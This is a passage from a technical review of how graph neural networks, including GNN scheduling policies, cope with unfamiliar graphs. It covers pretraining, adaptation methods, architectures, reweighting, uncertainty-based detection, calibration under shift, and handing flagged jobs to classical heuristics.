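| NCI1 (molecules) | 65.9 | 67.8 | +1.9 | 11.7 |
| D&D (proteins) | 76.3 | 74.9 | −1.4 | 5.2 |
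| Average | 63.5 | 67.5 | +4.0 | |

Accuracy improved most on Proteins, even though ordinary training had lost none there on large graphs. On Deezer, where ordinary training had lost 15 points, accuracy rose by less than 3. Part of the benefit may therefore come from generally better embeddings rather than from correcting for the shift.

Access to the new graphs alone wasn't enough. Four other pretraining tasks, such as reconstructing hidden node features, used the same graphs but lowered the average to between 57.1% and 60.1%. The order of training also mattered, since training the network on the pattern-tree task and the real task at the same time gave an average of 63.6%, almost the same as ordinary training.

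On generated graphs, pretraining halved the error in predicting the size of the largest clique, but it didn't solve edge counting or degree prediction. That is surprising, because with identical features the second layer of the pattern tree has as many nodes as the root has neighbours. A likely reason is that the final layers still learned the real task only from small graphs. If so, pretraining a policy's encoder can leave the scorer's mistakes in place.

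Other methods adjust the training graph to resemble the new one. *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Li and Feng) addresses the case where nodes of the same class have different kinds of neighbours in the two graphs. For example, papers on one subject may mostly cite each other in the training graph but cite other subjects more often in the new one. The paper's reweighting method improved results most where structure had changed a lot. *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) also corrects for a change in how common each class is. Both methods need nodes to be divided into classes, and a scheduler's tasks may not be.

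A network can also be adapted after deployment. *Test-Time Adaptation of Graph Neural Networks under Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aligns the mean and spread of the new embeddings, and a typical embedding for each class, with those from training. It reports better results than EERM and two other methods on artificial shifts, changes over time and moves between domains. Alignment could be harmful when the right answers have changed. If embeddings of old jobs correctly encode critical paths of about 8 and those of new jobs correctly encode 3, giving both groups the same mean removes a difference that the scorer needs.

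### A few labelled examples

Yehudai and colleagues also added between one and ten large labelled graphs to the training set. Average accuracy rose with each addition. Pattern-tree pretraining still helped with one or five labelled graphs, but with ten, ordinary training did about as well. On the generated tasks, just one labelled graph improved results significantly. If someone can solve a few of the new cases, adding them to the training set is probably the first repair to try.

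For a policy, the extra examples can be an expert's decisions or rewards from practice on the new graphs. Fine-tuning made Arowolo and Cremer's power-flow model accurate on a new grid, and it helped robot controllers on new bodies. None of the scheduling studies described earlier fine-tuned a GNN policy on jobs of a new shape, so there is no comparable result for schedulers.

Rewards alone may not be enough to adapt a policy to new jobs. *TFR-GNN* (2026) describes an attempt to train a scheduler from scratch by reinforcement learning on a single processor. The classical heuristic HEFT was a strong local optimum, meaning almost every small change to its schedules made them worse. Training never found a set of coordinated changes that would have improved results by up to 52%. A policy that already schedules about as well as HEFT could get stuck in the same way when it is trained on new jobs.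 Expert schedules for a few of those jobs would at least give it examples of better solutions.

### A different architecture

Some designs lose less accuracy on unfamiliar graphs without needing any data from them. Guo and colleagues' 2024 comparison found that attention beat a fixed average by a statistically significant margin on 7 of 11 datasets, though the gain was sometimes tiny. On one version of the arXiv citation network with a shift in node degree, attention raised accuracy on unfamiliar nodes from 59.05% to 59.32%, still about 19 points below accuracy on familiar ones. On another version, it raised accuracy from 60.13% to 63.07%.

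They also tested decoupled networks, which separate the learned layers from the exchange of information between neighbours. Networks that applied the learned layers first beat the standard design on 9 of 11 datasets, while those that exchanged information first did so on 5. One plausible reason is that learned layers placed first receive only the node's own features, so an unfamiliar neighbourhood can't push their inputs out of range. Such a network then averages the results over neighbours with fixed weights, which can work for classifying papers but can't compute a critical path, because that requires a maximum over children at every step.

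DGat, which combines attention and decoupling, had the best accuracy of seven designs on unfamiliar data in 9 of 11 cases. On the first arXiv version it reached 60.12%, which still left a gap of 17.6 points. For this kind of shift, the choice of architecture recovered only a small part of the loss.

Niv and Rabin found much larger differences. They compared a graph isomorphism network that has an extra node linked to all others, a transformer in which every node attends to every other, and a hybrid that combines message passing with attention. In two of their tests, the network has to recognise which of three small motifs a graph contains, after a change in either the graph's size or the base graph around the motif. The table gives accuracy on unfamiliar data after ordinary training, in per cent:

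| What changes | Message passing | Attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph size | 37.2 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| Base graph | 47.2 | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| Sentence length | 69.6 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| Image colour | 28.7 | 23.4 | 87.0 |

All three networks scored above 90% on familiar graphs in the first two tests, so the shift caused the message-passing network's failure there. Attention isn't always enough, though, since the pure transformer got only 46.4% right on the colour test even with familiar images.

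The comparison doesn't prove that attention caused the advantage. The transformer gets its information about edges from features precomputed with random walks. The hybrid uses these features too, but Niv and Rabin don't describe them as part of the message-passing network. Correct structural features may therefore explain some of the advantage, as they may in Ahir and colleagues' scheduler. The hybrid also contains ordinary message-passing layers, so these layers alone don't make a network fail.

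### A different loss

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. If the distribution of new graphs were known, the right weights would follow from

$$\mathbb{E}_{test}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{train}\left[\frac{P_{test}(G)}{P_{train}(G)}\,\ell\right]$$

where ℓ is the loss on graph *G*. If 10% of the training jobs are fans but half of the new jobs will be, each fan should get a weight of 5 and each chain a weight of 5/9.

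Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Dynamic Reweighting for Distribution Shifts on Graph*, designed a method for cases where the new distribution is unknown. During training, it moves weight between nodes along the graph's edges, so the weights reflect the graph's structure. They prove that this gives a form of robustness to distribution shift, and they report markedly better node classification. But no reweighting method can supply missing examples. If the training set contains no fans, $P_{train}$ is zero for a fan, and the network will never see a task with six children, however the chains are weighted.

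Other losses are designed to make the network rely only on the part of a graph that determines the label. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) splits each graph into such a part and a "spurious" remainder, and criticises earlier methods for not separating the two reliably. Scheduling problems often can't be split this way. With plenty of machines, the tasks on the critical path determine the fan's makespan of 3, but with two machines the makespan is 5 and depends on all eight tasks.

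Extra terms in the loss can also reduce accuracy. All six special training methods that Niv and Rabin tried lowered the hybrid's accuracy by 1 to 19 points on graphs of unfamiliar size. Guo and colleagues found that EERM lowered every design's accuracy on some datasets.

### Can the network's own uncertainty give a warning?

If no repair is reliable, an operator would at least like to know when a graph is unfamiliar. A common signal is the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities:

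$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

A detector raises an alarm when the entropy is high. The entropy is 0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 for two equal probabilities.

An ensemble of networks trained from different random starts allows a finer distinction. Let $p^{(m)}$ be the prediction of network *m*, and $\bar p$ the average over all *M* networks. Their disagreement is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})$$

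If two networks both give each of two answers a probability of 0.5, their disagreement is zero, and the case itself may be ambiguous. If one gives the first answer a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, their disagreement is 0.69, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer.

Bazhenov and colleagues tested both signals on their structural splits. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar node gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are some of the results for plain entropy:

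| Graph | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Computer | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Amazon-Photo | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| OGB-Products | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| CoraML | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| PubMed | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Average of eight graphs | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Entropy detected changes in popularity and locality fairly well. For density, it was no better than guessing on average and worse than guessing on several graphs. Standard GNNs can't measure density, which would explain a score of 0.5, the score for guessing. A score of 0.36 means that the network was usually more confident on the unfamiliar nodes. The unfamiliar nodes include hubs, where averaging over many neighbours may make the network confident without good reason, or may simply make the node easy to classify.

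The detection failures may matter less than they seem to, because the density scores correlate at about 0.80 with the relative loss of accuracy across the eight graphs. Detection was good on CoraML, where accuracy fell by 17%, and poor on OGB-Products, where it fell by 0.1%. Eight graphs is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that entropy responds more to difficulty, an operator's main concern, than to unfamiliarity. Still, entropy can miss harmful shifts. On Amazon-Computer, accuracy fell by 8% but the score was only 0.44.

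Ensembles did best on the locality split, while plain entropy did best on popularity. An architectural change that improved accuracy on unfamiliar nodes made detection worse on all seven graphs tested for popularity and on six of seven for locality. Both effects can occur together because a network that treats familiar and unfamiliar nodes alike will often classify both correctly, but its outputs then differ less between the two groups, which makes them harder for a detector to separate.

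Entropy is even harder to interpret in a policy. For a policy that only picks tasks, the entropy is always zero in the chain of eight, however bad the embeddings are, because there is never more than one task to pick. When the fan's six identical tasks become ready, the policy gives them equal probabilities, so the entropy is 1.79, even though any order is equally good. The embedding norm, another possible signal, also misses some failures.

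### Confidence under shift

An operator who wants to act on a network's confidence needs it to be calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In July 2026, Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, worked out how a change in the graph affects this for a simple GNN that averages over neighbours and has two classes. Let $h_s$ and $h_t$ be the shares of edges that join nodes of the same class in the training graph and the new graph, and let ρ measure how clearly the features separate the classes. For a graph where this share is *h*, let

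$$S(h) = \frac{2h-1}{1 + 4\rho\,h(1-h)}$$

Bahi's result depends on how this quantity changes from the training graph to the new one, which the ratio $\kappa = S(h_t)/S(h_s)$ measures.

When the network's confidence is σ(*t*), where σ is the logistic function and *t* is the size of its score, its real accuracy is σ(κ*t*). If ρ = 1 and the share of same-class edges falls from 0.8 to 0.6, κ is about 0.28, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right only about 65% of the time.

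The degree cancels out of this formula only if it is the same in both graphs. Otherwise, Bahi's expressions for the mean and variance of the scores imply an extra factor of $d_t/d_s$, the new degree divided by the old one. Doubling the number of neighbours would therefore double κ and make the network too cautious, because averaging over more neighbours reduces noise.

In theory, dividing every score by a "temperature" of 1/κ restores calibration. Operators usually fit the temperature on labelled data, but they have no labels for the new graph. Bahi's method, STAC, instead estimates the network's accuracy from its confidence and from how stable its predictions are under small changes to the input. It then picks the temperature that makes average confidence equal to that estimate.

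On generated graphs with a shift in features, STAC cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.203 to 0.100, but it widened the gap on all five real graphs. The worst case was a network of Amazon ratings, where the gap grew from 0.085 to 0.432 because STAC estimated an accuracy of 81% when it was 38%. Fitting a single number, the temperature, with the true labels reduced the gap to 0.024 or less on all five real graphs, but nobody can yet estimate that number reliably without labels.

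Rewiring 75% of the edges raised the gap from 0.07 to 0.14 on one graph but changed it little on two others. Even perfect temperature scaling wouldn't change which action scores highest, so calibration can improve a warning but not the choice of action.

### Checks on the graph itself

A scheduler can also inspect a job before computing any embeddings. The simplest check is whether the job's depth, width, highest degree and parallelism ratio are within the ranges seen in training. A more detailed check is to count how many of the job's tasks have a *d*-pattern that didn't appear in training.

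Suppose the training set consists of the chain of eight and the fan of eight. A new job also has eight tasks of one unit each. Task 1 leads to tasks 2, 3 and 4, which all lead to task 5, which is followed by tasks 6, 7 and 8 in sequence. Its critical path has 6 units of work, so its parallelism ratio is 8/6, or about 1.33.

| Measure | Range in training | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 to 8 | 6 |
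| Width | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Highest degree | 2 to 6 | 4 |
| Parallelism ratio | 1 to 2.67 | 1.33 |

The job passes every range check. But task 1 has degree 3 and task 5 has degree 4, which no task in training has, so 2 of 8 tasks, or 25%, have unseen 1-patterns. For 2-patterns, the neighbours' degrees count too:

| Tasks | Degree | Neighbours' degrees | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | No |
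| 2, 3 and 4 | 2 | 3, 4 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No |
| 6 | 2 | 2, 4 | No |
| 7 | 2 | 1, 2 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

That makes 6 of 8 tasks, or 75%. A chain of 80 tasks gives the opposite result, because all its 2-patterns are familiar but its depth is ten times the maximum in training. So both kinds of check are worth running.

Neither measures harm. GNNs have performed well on random graphs where nearly every 3-pattern was new, so a useful alarm needs a baseline, such as the share of unseen patterns in held-out jobs from the training distribution. The result also depends on how finely the check distinguishes degrees. If it groups all degrees of 3 or more together, the share of unseen 1-patterns in the new job drops from 25% to zero. Separate range checks can also miss unusual combinations. A job with a depth of 8 and a width of 6 would pass, although no training job is both deep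 and wide.

### Handing over to a heuristic

Once a check raises an alarm, the system can let a classical heuristic handle the graph. Whether this pays depends on how often the alarm is right. Let *q* be the share of unfamiliar graphs, *t* the share of those that the check detects, and *f* the share of familiar graphs that set off a false alarm. If the policy beats the heuristic by *g* on familiar graphs and trails it by *l* on unfamiliar ones, the average gain from the switch is

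$$q\,t\,l - (1-q)\,f\,g$$

Suppose 10% of jobs are unfamiliar, and the policy beats the baseline by 5% on familiar jobs but trails it by 10% on the rest. If flagged jobs go to the baseline, a check that catches 80% of unfamiliar jobs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones raises the average result by about 0.35 percentage points compared with using the policy for every job. A check that flags half of all jobs at random lowers it by 1.75 points.

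The clearest trial of such a switch comes from video streaming rather than graphs. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested it on Pensieve, a learned policy that chooses the quality of each piece of a video. The fallback was a simple rule based on how much video the player has buffered. Pensieve beat this rule on networks like those it trained on, but on others it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than random choice.

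Rotman and colleagues tried three alarms. One compared recent network speeds with those in training. The other two measured disagreement, one among five policies and the other among five estimates of future reward. The team set the thresholds so that all three variants performed equally well on familiar networks, better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone.

Across 30 combinations of training network and unfamiliar test network, all three alarms improved Pensieve's worst, average and median results. The check on network speeds had the highest worst-case and average results. It also took the least time to train, at under eight seconds compared with about eight hours for each extra policy. Disagreement among policies worked worst, and its average result was below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that several good policies can differ even on familiar networks,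 so the threshold has to be set so high that the alarm misses real trouble.

That is encouraging for checks on the graph itself, which also look only at the input. But network speed is a single number that changes over time, and four of the six kinds of network in the trial were artificial. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, by Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, has since proposed a detector based on how one state follows another. In a scheduler, it might raise a warning when one finished task makes six others ready, if that never happened in training.

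The nearest evidence for GNN policies comes from de Jong and colleagues' work on a power grid, where the policy completed more days when a search program took over whenever a line was overloaded. An overload triggered the search program whether or not the grid was familiar.

An operator must also choose the fallback. *TFR-GNN* reports that no single scheduling heuristic is always best, because the best one depends on how busy the machines are and how often they fail. *Split-Gate Pooled-Evidence Stochastic-Rollout Scheduling for Timely Progressive Edge Inference* (2026) describes a scheduler with two fallback rules. It simulates possible futures under both and fixes its choice before the final test.

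Some schedulers could avoid the detection problem. If the running times of a job's tasks are known in advance, a simulator can compute the makespans of the policy's schedule and the heuristic's, and the operator can run the shorter schedule. In the simulator, the chosen schedule is never longer than the heuristic's, however unfamiliar the job. The method is less dependable when running times are uncertain or new jobs keep arriving, because the schedule that looks shorter at the start may turn out to be longer.
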